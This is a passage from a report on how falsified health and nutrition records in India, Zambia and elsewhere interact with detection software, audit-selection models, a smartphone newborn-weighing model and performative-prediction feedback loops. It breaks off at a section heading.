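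Even that figure may make the system look slightly better than it is. During the field check, the team found that the haemoglobin test gave readings only in steps of two, because staff had to judge the colour of a strip. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers changed the haemoglobin rule to allow for this and then reported results using the new rule. The change made the system fairer, but it also meant that the same observations helped both to improve the system and to test it.

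A more basic limit is that software that reads only the records can catch lazy or contradictory inventions, but it can't distinguish careful, plausible ones from real results. One worker went undetected after filling in all her urine results from experience, without doing any tests.

An earlier version of the project's software used a neural network to predict which group another part of the software would put a worker in. It was highly accurate, but this meant little because the software had produced the labels itself, and the monitors found the results unconvincing. Another version had three extra rules about tests that women were supposed to get at larger health centres. Khushi Baby dropped them after an ethical review, because a nurse-midwife doesn't control whether her patients make the trip.

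In 2021, the researchers were about to install the system on a government server. 3ie's *Improving government health services and data collection in Rajasthan, India* later reported a rise in immunisation rates, but that rise came from Khushi Baby's digital health records, not from the diligence score. The field check tested only whether the score identified the right people, so it is still unclear whether using the score makes records more accurate.

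The earlier version of the paper also proposed giving records from diligent workers more weight when training a model to predict pregnancy outcomes. This would reduce the influence of a worker who writes 120/80 for everyone, but not of the one who invented plausible urine results. If workers in remote villages have the worst equipment and therefore the worst scores, the model would also learn less about the women there.

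### Choosing which clinics to audit in Zambia

Software can instead select which clinics' records a person should check. Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman tested this in *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* (2019), with data from a 2012–2014 pilot in Zambia. Clinics in ten rural districts earned a fee each time they provided one of nine maternal and child health services, and the bonuses added about 10% to staff salaries. This gave clinics a reason to report more services than they provided, but visiting every clinic to check is expensive.

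A survey team used tally sheets and registers to recount the services that 140 clinics, 105 in the pilot and 35 in other districts, had provided in 2013. The researchers classified a clinic as over-reporting if its own figures would have earned it at least 10% more than the recount. Between 15% and 23% of clinics over-reported in any quarter, and 58% never did.

The researchers then trained several models to identify clinics that over-reported. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on the first quarter and used it to classify the other three. The table compares it with simpler approaches. The table's last row is calculated from the share of clinics that over-reported.

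| Approach | What the figure counts | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit clinics at random | Visited clinics that over-reported | 19% | 15% | 23% | 20% |
| Revisit the previous quarter's over-reporters | Visited clinics that over-reported | – | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Random forest | All clinics classified correctly | 87% | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Call every clinic honest | All clinics classified correctly | 81% | 85% | 77% | 80% |

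Grover and colleagues compare the 87% with the 19%, but the two figures measure different things. Calling every clinic honest would have been right for 81% of clinics in the first quarter, without finding a single over-reporter. The random forest did only a little better than this approach in the first three quarters, and slightly worse in the fourth. The paper also reports that, in the first quarter, 90% of the clinics the model flagged had over-reported, and that it flagged 85% of all over-reporters. Together, these figures would mean that the model classified about 95% of clinics correctly, not 87%, so the researchers must have calculated the figures in different ways.

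A bigger problem is that the model's inputs included both the clinic's reported numbers and the recounted ones, and over-reporting is defined as the difference between the two. The recounted numbers exist only after someone has visited the clinic. A health ministry deciding where to send its auditors next month would not have them, so the test doesn't show how well the model could select clinics to audit.

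This also undermines the estimated savings. Grover and colleagues calculate that the net cost of an audit would fall from $2,039 at a randomly chosen clinic to $728 at one chosen by the model. That assumes 88% of the chosen clinics over-reported and that each of them forfeits its whole quarterly bonus of about $1,900. Under the same assumptions, going back to the previous quarter's over-reporters would have a net cost of about $1,550 per audit. This needs no machine learning, but it does require audits from the previous quarter.

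The recount only compares a clinic's report with the clinic's own paperwork. In Burkina Faso, staff wrote false consultations directly into the registers, and a recount there would have counted them as genuine. A model trained on such recounts would learn to find clinics that make arithmetic errors or inflate their monthly totals, but would miss those that also falsify the register.

Grover and colleagues used only past data, so clinics had no chance to respond to the model. They warn that clinics might do so, and suggest retraining it from time to time on a fresh random sample. A live comparison of tax audits in Senegal gives further reason for caution. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (2022) compared audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by a risk-scoring algorithm. The inspectors picked larger firms and found similar rates of evasion, so they uncovered more money. Experienced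 clinic supervisors may likewise know things that never reach the database.

### What happens when a score has consequences

The main objection to a detection score is that it can become another target. A worker who could lose money or status because of her score has a reason to improve it, which can be easier than improving her records.

A nurse-midwife in Rajasthan could improve her score without measuring anyone's blood pressure. Suppose she is in the middle on ten of the eleven rules but writes 120/80 so often that she gets 0.9 on the blood pressure rule. Her score is 1.82, and lower is better. If she starts writing 118/76 and 122/78 instead, and her number for that rule falls to 0.1, her score improves to 1.58. That improvement of 0.24 is larger than the one seen in workers whom monitors accompanied for a week in 2021, who scored on average 0.16 better than they had in the past.

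A developer who used the data would also be worse off. Hundreds of identical readings are easy to spot and remove, but invented readings that vary look like real measurements.

Keeping the rules secret might delay this. The earlier version of the Rajasthan paper withheld most of them for confidentiality, but the published version lists all 11. Secrecy also conflicts with the groups' purpose of telling each worker what to do better, because telling her that she records 120/80 too often reveals the rule.

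Supporters reply that a score can direct help instead of punishment. Karunasena and colleagues point out that the nurse-midwives receive a fixed salary and face no financial penalties for their data. The plan was to commend the ten best workers and to encourage the 20 worst with phone messages and personal conversations about what was going wrong. If a poor score brings a new blood pressure cuff, a worker has little reason to hide her problems. Wrong scores also do less harm when they lead to help. The monitors disagreed with six of the 19 poor ratings. Visiting those six workers unnecessarily would waste some time, while cutting their pay would punish people who may have done nothing wrong.

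This reply is convincing only if the people in charge keep to the plan. The district rankings that Meghani and colleagues studied carried no official penalties either, but superiors threatened to hold back salaries over them. In Telangana, scorecards with no money attached seem to have led some secretaries to inflate their reports. Commending the top ten already creates a ranking, and a government that has the scores on its own server can later use them for something else. The plan also depends on having enough help to give. The software classified more than half of the workers as non-diligent, which doesn't narrow the search much for an organisation with few monitors.

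The Zambian proposal can't avoid the problem this way, because most of its savings come from fines. Its safeguard is different. The model only chooses whom to visit, and the clinic loses money only if the auditor finds a discrepancy. Rajasthan could likewise use the score to decide where to send a monitor, but not to judge the worker. A government should not treat a better average score as proof that the data have improved, because inventing more varied entries would also improve the score.

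### Estimating a newborn's weight from a phone video

If software produced the measurement, the worker would have no number to alter. Wadhwani AI, an Indian institute, is trying this with an app called Shishu Maapan. It is used mostly by ASHAs (accredited social health activists), village health workers who visit newborns at home six times in the first six weeks. They normally weigh the baby in a cloth hung from a spring balance. The balance reads only to the nearest 100 g, the baby wriggles, and a worried mother may support the baby from below.

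*NurtureNet* (Khandelwal, Arvind and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind the app. The baby lies undressed on a sheet next to a 30 cm wooden ruler, which provides scale. The worker films the baby for about 12 seconds, moving her phone overhead in an arc. The software takes 25 frames from the video, and an image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe what it shows. The model combines these lists into one by keeping the highest value at each position. It then uses the combined list, the baby's age and the recorded birth weight to estimate the baby's current weight, length, and head and chest circumference.

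During training, the model also had to outline the baby and locate points on the body. This trained it to use features of the baby instead of the bedsheet, and reduced its error. The researchers also shrank it from 122 to 15 megabytes so that it runs offline on a cheap phone. The smaller version was off by an average of 118 g, compared with 114 g for the full one.

The table shows the average error on babies that the model had not seen in training.

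| True weight | Visits | Video alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 kg | 40 | 208 g | 127 g |
| 2–2.5 kg | 226 | 135 g | 108 g |
| 2.5–3 kg | 420 | 112 g | 98 g |
| 3–3.5 kg | 353 | 137 g | 115 g |
| 3.5–4 kg | 179 | 148 g | 124 g |
| 4–5 kg | 73 | 245 g | 188 g |
| All | 1,291 | 139 g | 114 g |

Four out of five of the model's estimates were within 180 g. In a separate small study, health workers with spring balances were off by an average of 183 g over 92 weighings, even though they knew someone was watching. The model may well be more accurate than the method it would replace, but the two figures come from different babies, and nobody has yet published a comparison in which ordinary ASHAs use both methods on the same babies.

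#### Whose measurements trained it

The labels came from filmed weighings, not routine records. Twenty-eight trained data collectors visited 3,439 newborns in two rural regions, placed each baby on a calibrated digital scale three times and filmed each weighing. Two people then independently recorded the readings from each film. Khandelwal and colleagues thank SEWA Rural, an organisation in Gujarat, and PGIMER, a medical institute in Chandigarh, for the data collection.

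The researchers discarded 22% of the visits, mostly because of problems with the weighing. In 982 cases the readings varied too much, and in others a hand was touching the scale or the display was out of focus. The staff were trained, had good equipment and knew they were being filmed, yet they failed to produce a usable weight in almost one visit in five. An ordinary register has no such check, so a similar share of bad weights would stay in it.

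This is the model's greatest strength, because it means the model could not learn from numbers that workers had adjusted to meet a target. But the test was less demanding than real use. The researchers put all of a baby's visits in either the training set or the test set, but both sets cover the same two regions and probably include the same collectors' work. They also removed the worst videos. The errors may be larger when an ASHA in another state films in a dark room after a short training session.

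#### Estimates drawn towards the average

When a prediction is uncertain, a value close to the average is usually the safest. Khandelwal and colleagues found that NurtureNet slightly overestimates the weight of light babies and underestimates that of heavy ones, which they attribute to the small number of very light and very heavy babies in the data. The overestimates matter more, because the lightest babies are the ones an ASHA most needs to find.

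Random errors from a spring balance make a population look worse nourished than it is, but estimates drawn towards the average make it look better nourished. As a rough illustration, suppose that the weights of babies of the same age have a standard deviation of 450 g, and that all of the model's error comes from drawing estimates towards the average. If 2.3% of the babies were truly below a z-score of −2, the model would put only about 1.7% there and miss a quarter of them. The real effect could be smaller, but the official rate of underweight would still be too low, even though nobody had falsified anything.

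Growth is harder to estimate than weight. After the first ten days or so, a healthy newborn gains roughly 200 g a week. If each weight estimate is off by 114 g on average and the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates a week apart will be off by about 160 g, nearly as much as the gain. The model also receives the baby's age and birth weight and has learned how much babies usually grow, so its estimates may rise even when a baby has stopped gaining weight. However, errors that repeat from one video of a baby to the next would partly cancel out. Khandelwal and colleagues visited babies repeatedly, so they could check how well the model measures growth by comparing estimated with true weight gain.

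### Is it tamper-proof?

Wadhwani AI's *Simplifying newborn anthropometry one smartphone video at a time* calls the measurements "tamper-proof". The app prevents the easiest form of manipulation, since the worker can't type 2.6 kg for a baby who weighs 2.3 kg. It also prevents errors in reading a dial or copying a figure. But the worker still makes several decisions that affect the record.

The health worker decides which babies to film. If she skips a sick newborn in a distant hamlet, the app has no video to analyse, and the average for her area improves. She could also film a healthy baby under another child's name. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the system as geo-tagged, so the location could show that she was in the right village, but not whether she had filmed a neighbour's baby instead.

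The ruler could also be used to falsify the estimate. A baby's weight is roughly proportional to the cube of its length, so if the baby looks 5% larger relative to the ruler, a model that relied entirely on the ruler would overestimate its weight by about 16%, or nearly 500 g for a 3 kg baby. The effect on NurtureNet is probably smaller, because it also uses other information. The same error could happen by accident if the ruler lies lower than the baby on a soft mattress.

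The recorded birth weight is also a weak point, because someone types it in when the baby is enrolled. Khandelwal and colleagues added random errors of up to 500 g in either direction, which increased the model's average error by only about 5 g. This suggests that careless entries do little harm, but deliberate changes usually go in one direction, as the birth weights from German hospitals showed. The test did not cover a clinic that records all its small babies as heavier than they were.

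A video, unlike a number in a register, can be checked by someone else. An auditor could confirm that it shows a newborn of the right age with the ruler in place, and could look for the same baby under two names. Parents' discomfort about filming makes such checks harder. Wadhwani AI designed the app so that videos don't stay on the worker's phone. This protects families, but it means an audit would depend on what the institute or the government keeps elsewhere and for how long. Without such audits, "tamper-resistant" would be a fairer description.

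### How far the app has spread

Wadhwani AI trained 44 ASHAs in Daman, a small coastal territory in western India, in June 2024, and later 92. The ASHAs it quotes were glad not to carry scales up several flights of stairs, but the institute said it was too early to judge the app's impact. Wadhwani AI's page for the app now reports more than 635 trained ASHAs in Daman and neighbouring districts, Arunachal Pradesh and Assam. It says they have registered about 5,600 newborns and captured accurate data for about 3,600. If the two figures cover the same period, about a third of the registered babies have no accurate measurement, and it matters whether those babies are smaller than the rest.

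By 30 September 2026, Wadhwani AI had about 2,000 ASHA users across its whole programme for mothers and newborns, which includes other tools. The model has probably changed, so the published error of 114 g may not describe the version that workers use today. Shaikh (2025) reported in the newspaper Mint that more than 30,000 infants had contributed to its training, nearly nine times as many as in the 2024 paper. Andhra Pradesh, a much larger state, launched a pilot of contactless AI measurement in June 2026, meant to record newborns' weight, height, and head, chest and arm measurements automatically, according to The New Indian Express' *Andhra to leverage AI for neonatal care* (2026).

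None of this yet replaces the weights in Poshan Tracker. NurtureNet works for babies up to 42 days old, who lie more or less still, unlike two-year-olds. Earlier attempts to estimate the height of children aged two to five relied on depth cameras, which cheap phones lack. The large gap between the tracker and the national survey covers children of all ages up to five, so an accurate tool for newborns would correct only a small part of it.

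### Checking faces instead of weights

India already uses automated identity checks on a large scale. Since 2024, Poshan Tracker has used face recognition to compare the face of the person collecting a food ration from a centre with the one on file. This makes it harder to record a ration for someone who never came or doesn't exist. A similar check would have caught some of the invented patients in Burkina Faso.

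Facial recognition can also introduce a new error. If the camera fails to recognise a mother, or the connection drops, the worker has to turn her away, hand over the food without recording it, or find a way round the check. If she is turned away, her child misses a meal. If the food goes unrecorded, the record wrongly shows that he missed one. If a developer then used these records to train a model to predict which families stop coming, some of the absences in the training data would be due to software failures. If those failures are more common in places with old phones and weak signals, families there would look less committed than they are.

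IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (July 2026) reported that the tracker follows the nutrition of more than 77 million children, with data authenticated through Aadhaar. Authentication can confirm that a record belongs to a real child, but it can't confirm the child's weight, which a worker types in.

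## Whether false records and model-set targets reinforce each other

Even when software checks or replaces entries, a programme that acts on a model's predictions can create a feedback loop, because those predictions can change the records that developers use to train and test the model's next version.

If the worker records the 24-month-old boy's weight as 9.8 kg instead of 9.6 kg, he counts as normal. His district's recorded underweight rate falls slightly, and if officials calculate the next target from that rate, the target falls too. A model trained on this record learns to classify boys like him as healthy. It rates him as low-risk, so the worker visits him less often and has fewer chances to weigh him correctly. When the developer tests the model, its prediction that he is healthy counts as correct because it matches the false record.

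The complete loops are still hypothetical for Poshan Tracker and e-PPGBM. Whether the loops would make records steadily worse depends on how workers respond and how much the data still reflect real measurements.

### When altering a record pays

A simple model of the worker's choice says that she alters a record if

G > p × F + M

Here G is what meeting the target is worth to her, p is the probability that someone catches her, and F is the penalty if they do. M is her moral cost, the smallest sum for which she would write something untrue.

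Suppose meeting the target earns her 500 rupees, the penalty is a month's salary of 5,500 rupees, her moral cost is 300 rupees, and one false record in 100 comes to light. Lying costs her 55 + 300 = 355 rupees on average, so she alters the record. If auditors caught one in 20, lying would cost her 275 + 300 = 575 rupees, and she would report honestly and lose the bonus. If she could reach the target by working harder, she would also weigh the extra work against lying.

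In Burkina Faso, nobody was sanctioned for false data in 28 months, so the expected penalty, p × F, was close to zero. Little except conscience and the effort of filling in the forms discouraged false reporting.

These costs can change as lying spreads. Indian district staff who saw other districts rise quickly in the ranking felt justified in altering their own data, which amounts to a fall in M. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) cites studies in which lax oversight or the design of the system made manipulation easier and more common. False records in one year can therefore make it easier to falsify records the next year.

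The model also assumes that people calculate, which *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace with more realistic behaviour. This may be necessary, because Pakistani health workers invented fewer visits when they were paid for each one they reported. The model could still explain that result if the payment also raised M or the workers' estimate of p.

### When officials base the next target on the last report

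Suppose 24% of a district's children are underweight and this never changes. The district first reports 20%. Officials then set each target 10% below the last report, and the district always reports exactly the target figure.

| Round | Target | Reported rate | Gap from the true 24% | Underweight children recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20.0% | 4.0 points | 17% |
| 1 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 6.0 points | 25% |
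| 2 | 16.2% | 16.2% | 7.8 points | 33% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 14.6% | 9.4 points | 39% |
| 4 | 13.1% | 13.1% | 10.9 points | 45% |

The dashboard shows underweight falling by a third, although no child is any heavier. The gap between the reported and actual rates has grown from 4 to 10.9 points because each target is based on the last false report, as if the reported improvement were real. A yearly cut of 2%, like the one in the Poshan Tracker slides, would also widen the gap if officials started from last year's dashboard figure, but not if they started from a survey.

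Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets "an almost universal feature" of economic planning. A factory under such a system earns more by doing well now but then faces a harder target. The same trade-off should restrain false reporting a little. A district that could get away with reporting 12% has a reason to stop at 18%, because a lower figure would make next year's target harder. It might even exaggerate the problem in the first year to get an easier target.

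The choice model suggests another limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the expected penalty and the moral cost together come to 5 rupees times the square of the gap in percentage points, because large lies are easier to spot and harder to justify. Meeting the target would then cost a worker 180 rupees in the first round, 304 in the second, 444 in the third and 592 in the fourth. With a 500-rupee bonus, she would stop meeting the target after the third round. But reporting the true figure would then show a jump from 14.6% to 24%, and higher offices ask about sudden rises. She might keep reporting 14.6%, so the gap would stop growing but not close.

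#### What a model adds

If officials let a model set each district's target instead, the model would be trained on the same reports and could spread false reporting from one district to another. Suppose two similar districts both have a true underweight rate of 24%, but one reports 24% and the other 20%. With no other data to distinguish them, a model would predict 22% for both, and a target 10% below that is 19.8%. The district that altered its figures misses the target by 0.2 percentage points, while the honest one misses by 4.2. The honest district now has more to gain from altering its records, and if it does, the next model will predict an even lower rate for both.

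### When false records become labels

A prediction can also affect an entry directly. If the app displays the weight it expects, a worker with a long queue may type a number close to it, or read a wobbling needle as closer to it than it is. The volunteers in North Toraja who missed stunted children may have read the height they expected, even though no app displayed one.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data therefore depend on which model people use. Developers usually respond by retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the latest data and putting it into use. A model is performatively stable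 if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so that retraining returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The quantity ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by a given amount. β measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error that training tries to minimise. γ measures how sharply that error curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit. Each retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the difference between two starting models. If that ratio is 0.3, at most 30% of the difference remains after one round and 9% after two.

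If feedback is too strong, retraining can fail to settle on a stable model. In one example, the outcome always contradicts the prediction, so the model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A nutrition programme might come close to this if it fed only the children whom the model flagged. Those children would recover, the others would decline, and the next model would flag the opposite group. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist when people respond strongly to predictions.

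#### A model that settles on the wrong rate

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses a simpler version, which divides the average outcome into a part that does not depend on the model and a part proportional to the model's prediction.

In the district with 24% underweight, suppose that workers weigh 70% of the children and copy the prediction for the other 30%. They also alter enough records to lower the reported rate by 4 points. The recorded rate is then

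0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × the predicted rate − 4

If the first model was trained on unfalsified data and predicts 24%, the workers record 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, and they record 18.8%. The next rounds give 18.4% and then 18.3%, where the recorded rate stops falling. The gap between the recorded rate and the original 24% has grown from 4 points to 5.7. In general, the final gap is 4 points divided by the share of children whom workers actually weigh.

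| Share of entries copied from the prediction | Final recorded rate | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 18.3% | 5.7 points |
| 50% | 16.0% | 8.0 points |
| 80% | 4.0% | 20.0 points |

In this example γ and β are equal, so the condition of Perdomo and colleagues is met as long as workers copy fewer than all of the entries. Retraining converges in every row of the table, but always to a rate that is too low.

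The falling target fits the same framework. Each report is 90% of the one before, so the process satisfies the condition and converges, but it doesn't depend on the children's actual health. If districts could meet every target on paper, the reported rate would settle at zero.

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when feedback is very strong. The predictions then follow what he calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. This helps only if the stable signal is accurate. Here it includes the 4 points that workers take off the underweight rate regardless of what the model predicts, so retraining preserves that error. The penalty would also lower the predicted underweight rate further.

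### When a healthy record means fewer visits

Workers with too little time could use predictions to decide whom to visit first. If a false record leads the model to predict that a thin child is healthy, workers will visit him later and collect less information about him than about children already recorded as malnourished. Something similar happened in Delhi without a model. Workers there updated a malnourished child's measurements every week and other children's every month, so a child wrongly recorded as healthy had roughly a quarter as many chances of a correct measurement.

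In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study what happens when a model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Their examples include medical diagnosis, where a clinic has basic measurements for every patient but a final diagnosis only for those it sends for testing. They prove that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows.

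The proof uses a deliberately extreme example, adapted here to children. Suppose every child in an area is underweight. One in ten lives near the centre, and the rest live in distant hamlets. The model has one adjustable number, and raising it increases the predicted risk for nearby children and lowers it for distant ones. Whenever the number is above zero, workers visit only the nearby children and find them all underweight. Retraining on these visits therefore pushes the number to its upper limit, and the model gives the distant children, who are also underweight, the lowest risk it can. With data on everyone, retraining would have set the number at zero and given every child the same 50% risk. This error arises without anyone falsifying a record or the model affecting the children's weights.

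This loop should be weaker in India than the example suggests, because the app prompts workers to enter a weight for every child every month. If a worker skips a child and copies his old weight, the error may correct itself, because the cut-off for underweight rises with age until the copied weight falls below it. The error won't correct itself this way if she enters a plausible gain instead.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy. For each person whose outcome nobody observed, the developer estimates a range for the probability of that outcome, then trains the model to limit its error in the worst case within that range. In the nutrition example, a survey might suggest that 15% to 35% of the unvisited children are underweight. The developer can calculate a limit on how far the resulting model is from one trained on full data, and a narrower range brings the two closer. In simulations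 of lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with complete data.

However, the method assumes that the observed outcomes are true. The developer supplies a range only for missing weights, so a false weight is used in training as if it were true.

### Testing a model on records it has changed

Developers usually judge a retrained model by how well it predicts new records. In the example where workers copy 30% of the entries, the model ends up predicting an underweight rate of 18.3%, which matches the records. Its average error is therefore zero, although the true rate is 24%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes a stable model as one that shapes the data so that "its own predictions look optimal in hindsight".

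False records can also distort the choice between models. Suppose a test covers 1,000 children from that district, of whom 240 are underweight but only 183 are recorded as underweight. A model that reproduces the records gets a perfect score. A model that correctly identifies all 240 is marked wrong on 57 children, so nearly a quarter of its alarms count as false. A developer who trusted the test would deploy the worse model, which would then influence the next set of records.

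A stable model is the best fit to the data its use produces, but a different model, once in use, might have a lower error on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the best model before anyone acts on predictions gives an effect of 0.20, the stable model gives 0.25, and the model with the lowest error after deployment gives 0.33. The last model's predictions are exaggerated, but they shift the outcomes in the same direction, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. A developer who tuned a nutrition app for accuracy on later records could similarly end up favouring whatever predictions workers copied most readily.

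Even accurate records can make a useful model look inaccurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, the prediction is wrong. Likewise, a child who recovers because a model prompted an early visit is counted as a false alarm. A false record can also leave a child marked healthy after a warning, and the programme's database may not distinguish this from a successful visit.

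### Designing the rule with manipulation in mind

Part of this research, strategic classification, deals with people who know or guess how a model will classify them and change their data to get a better result, as long as the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home counts towards university admission. The developer has to choose a rule that still works after people have responded to it.

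How much people respond depends mainly on the effort, risk and discomfort involved. In a standard formulation, they shift a feature by an amount proportional to how heavily the rule counts it and inversely proportional to the burden of changing it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) connects this to retraining. The lighter the burden, the more sensitive the data are to changes in the model. At a sensitivity of 0.7, where 1 means the data move as fast as the model, a developer would need about 11 times as much data to make prediction ranges as reliable as they would be if the data did not respond. Typing a different patient weight takes a few seconds, so unless workers fear being caught or dislike lying, their records are at the sensitive end.

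#### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured these costs and built them into the decision rule. They tested the method in Kenya with a phone app that imitated digital lenders, which base loan decisions on how people use their phones. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), describes 1,557 participants recruited in Nairobi.

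The researchers first recorded how people used their phones without any incentive, then randomly offered small payments for particular behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. One extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. A cent for each person called during working hours led to only one extra person called for every two participants, so texts were much easier to manipulate. Ease of manipulation also varied between people, with those at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

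An ordinary model uses the weights that best fit people's unmanipulated behaviour. The robust method calculates how each person would change their behaviour in response to a given set of weights, and uses the weights that give the smallest error after that change. In the rule for predicting high incomes, this cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app judged them to be high earners, for example. Some saw the exact rule. Showing the rule worsened the ordinary rule's performance by 23% and the robust rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 points. In the 2020 version, the robust rule's typical error after disclosure was $4.31, 13% lower than the ordinary rule's $4.93.

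Neither rule was good at identifying the right people. Before any manipulation, phone use explained about 2% of the variation in income, and the average payout was only about $3. The experiment shows only that designing a rule with manipulation in mind makes the rule less vulnerable to it.

The 2020 paper also simulated the usual alternative, waiting for people to manipulate the rule and then retraining. Retraining on only the latest data kept switching between two poor rules. Retraining on all past data took over a thousand rounds to get close to the robust rule's performance. The researchers picked this case to show how badly retraining can fail, so it does not show how often retraining fails.

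#### Whether the method would work for health records

In Kenya, the researchers had asked people about their incomes before any reward depended on them, so they had an answer that participants could not change later. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume, in their simulation of bank loans, that applicants can alter their financial data but not whether they eventually default. An Anganwadi worker can alter both the inputs and the outcome, because the weight recorded today is the label for last month's prediction. A robust rule could rely less on easily invented entries and more on, say, the season or a family's distance from the centre, but it could not detect that the label was false.

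The method also works best when a developer can observe behaviour before any incentives exist, which is no longer possible in India or Indonesia. An appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) extends the method to data that people may already have manipulated. This requires random variation in the incentive for each behaviour, so a ministry would have to vary its bonuses at random between workers, as the Pakistani trial did. The results also depend more on whether the model of behaviour is right.

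Rough estimates of the costs might still be useful. When the researchers used survey answers instead of experiments, they overestimated the cost of sending extra texts about a hundredfold. Their model still predicts that a rule based on those answers would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement for the income rule, but they did not test the survey-based rule on participants.

Another approach is to learn from people who had nothing to gain by cheating. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) collects labels only from people whom the model still classifies as negative, because under the paper's assumptions they would not have altered their data. By analogy, if workers are under pressure to report healthy children, a child they still record as underweight probably is underweight. Such records could help train a model to recognize underweight children, but the children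 in them may not be typical of those whom workers hid.

### Reasons to expect a stable gap

The strongest argument that the distortion does not grow is that many biases are constant. If every worker's scale reads 300 g too high, or every worker adds 300 g, the recorded rate will be too low but will still rise and fall with the true one. A model trained on those records would still rank children roughly in the right order. As Björkegren and colleagues point out in a 2020 paper, manipulation does little harm to prediction when everyone manipulates to the same degree. Most of the damage comes from differences in how much people manipulate.

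A bias from earlier false records can disappear. Suppose the first model learned from such records and predicts that 20% of children are underweight, when the true figure is 24%. Workers have since stopped altering entries, and they weigh 70% of the children and copy the prediction for the rest. They record 22.8% underweight in the first round. After the model is retrained on those records, they record 23.6%, and further rounds soon bring the figure close to 24%. Copying predictions makes the old error last longer, but each round of weighing removes most of what is left.

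Officials can also break the target loop by setting the target 10% below the result of an independent survey. If that result stays at 24%, the target stays at 21.6% however low the reports go. The district that reports 20% already meets it and has no reason to go lower. Giving the survey only part of the weight also helps. If the target were 10% below the average of the survey result and the last report, reports would settle at 19.6%, which is 4.4 points below the survey result. With a quarter of the weight on the survey, reports would stop falling at 16.6%, which is still far too low.

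*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves something similar for retraining. If a quarter of the data comes from a source that the model cannot influence, retraining is guaranteed to converge under feedback up to a third stronger than it otherwise could. If half does, the feedback can be up to twice as strong. The outside source has to be fairly steady, because a model retrained on a rapidly changing population can do badly even without feedback.

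Outcomes that workers cannot edit would have the same effect. In the Chandigarh trials, hired teams weighed the children, so a worker could not make her target easier or harder by changing her register. India's coverage bonus also gives workers little direct reason to compete for lower underweight rates.

These are good reasons to doubt that distortion must grow without limit, but they depend on somebody continuing to measure children independently. National surveys take place years apart and can't provide a target for a single centre. Basing a target on a survey also doesn't correct the labels in the records. Even if workers stopped exaggerating further, a model trained on their records could still miss the same thin children.

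### How to tell the cases apart

A falling underweight rate in the records fits nearly every case, including real improvement. The cases differ in what else should happen.

| What is happening | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Children are getting healthier | Repeated surveys fall along with the records |
| The bias is constant | The gap between records and repeated surveys stays about the same |
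| Targets follow the last report | The gap widens after each new target, and reports cluster just inside it |
| Workers copy predictions | Entries are closer to the prediction where workers can see it than where they can't |
| Low-risk children get fewer visits | Outsiders who weigh children at random find the largest errors among those the model ranked lowest |

Hardt offers a quick test for copying. In the example, the recorded rate fell by 1.2 points after the first retraining and by 0.36 after the second. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.3, the share of entries that workers copied. Three successive models are enough for this calculation, but a poor harvest, a new bonus or any other change between versions would make the estimate wrong.

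An experiment would avoid that problem. A programme could keep running the model but hide its predictions from workers at randomly chosen centres. If records at the other centres moved closer to the predictions but independent weighings did not, the predictions would be changing what workers wrote, not how children grew. Officials could test the target loop in the same way, by basing some districts' targets on a survey and others' on the last report.

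India's next national survey will give a rough first answer. In September 2023, Poshan Tracker's underweight rate was about 14 percentage points below the last survey's, and by August 2026 the tracker showed 11%. If the new survey found about 25%, the gap would be unchanged and much of the recorded improvement would be real. If it still found about 32%, the gap would have grown to 21 points. That would be strong evidence that the bias had changed, but the cause could be pressure from targets or a change in which children workers measured.

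## Whether working models have already learned from distorted records

A complete feedback loop in child nutrition is still theoretical. Researchers have trained models on the records of field workers and clinics, and in other parts of health care they have measured or simulated how records change once a model or payment formula is in use. None of these studies follows a nutrition programme from a target set by a model, through false entries made to meet it, to a new model trained on those entries. The closest examples are two nutrition models trained on the kinds of records that researchers elsewhere have found to be unreliable, but neither comes with an audit of the records it was trained on.

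### Two models trained on routine records, and one on surveys

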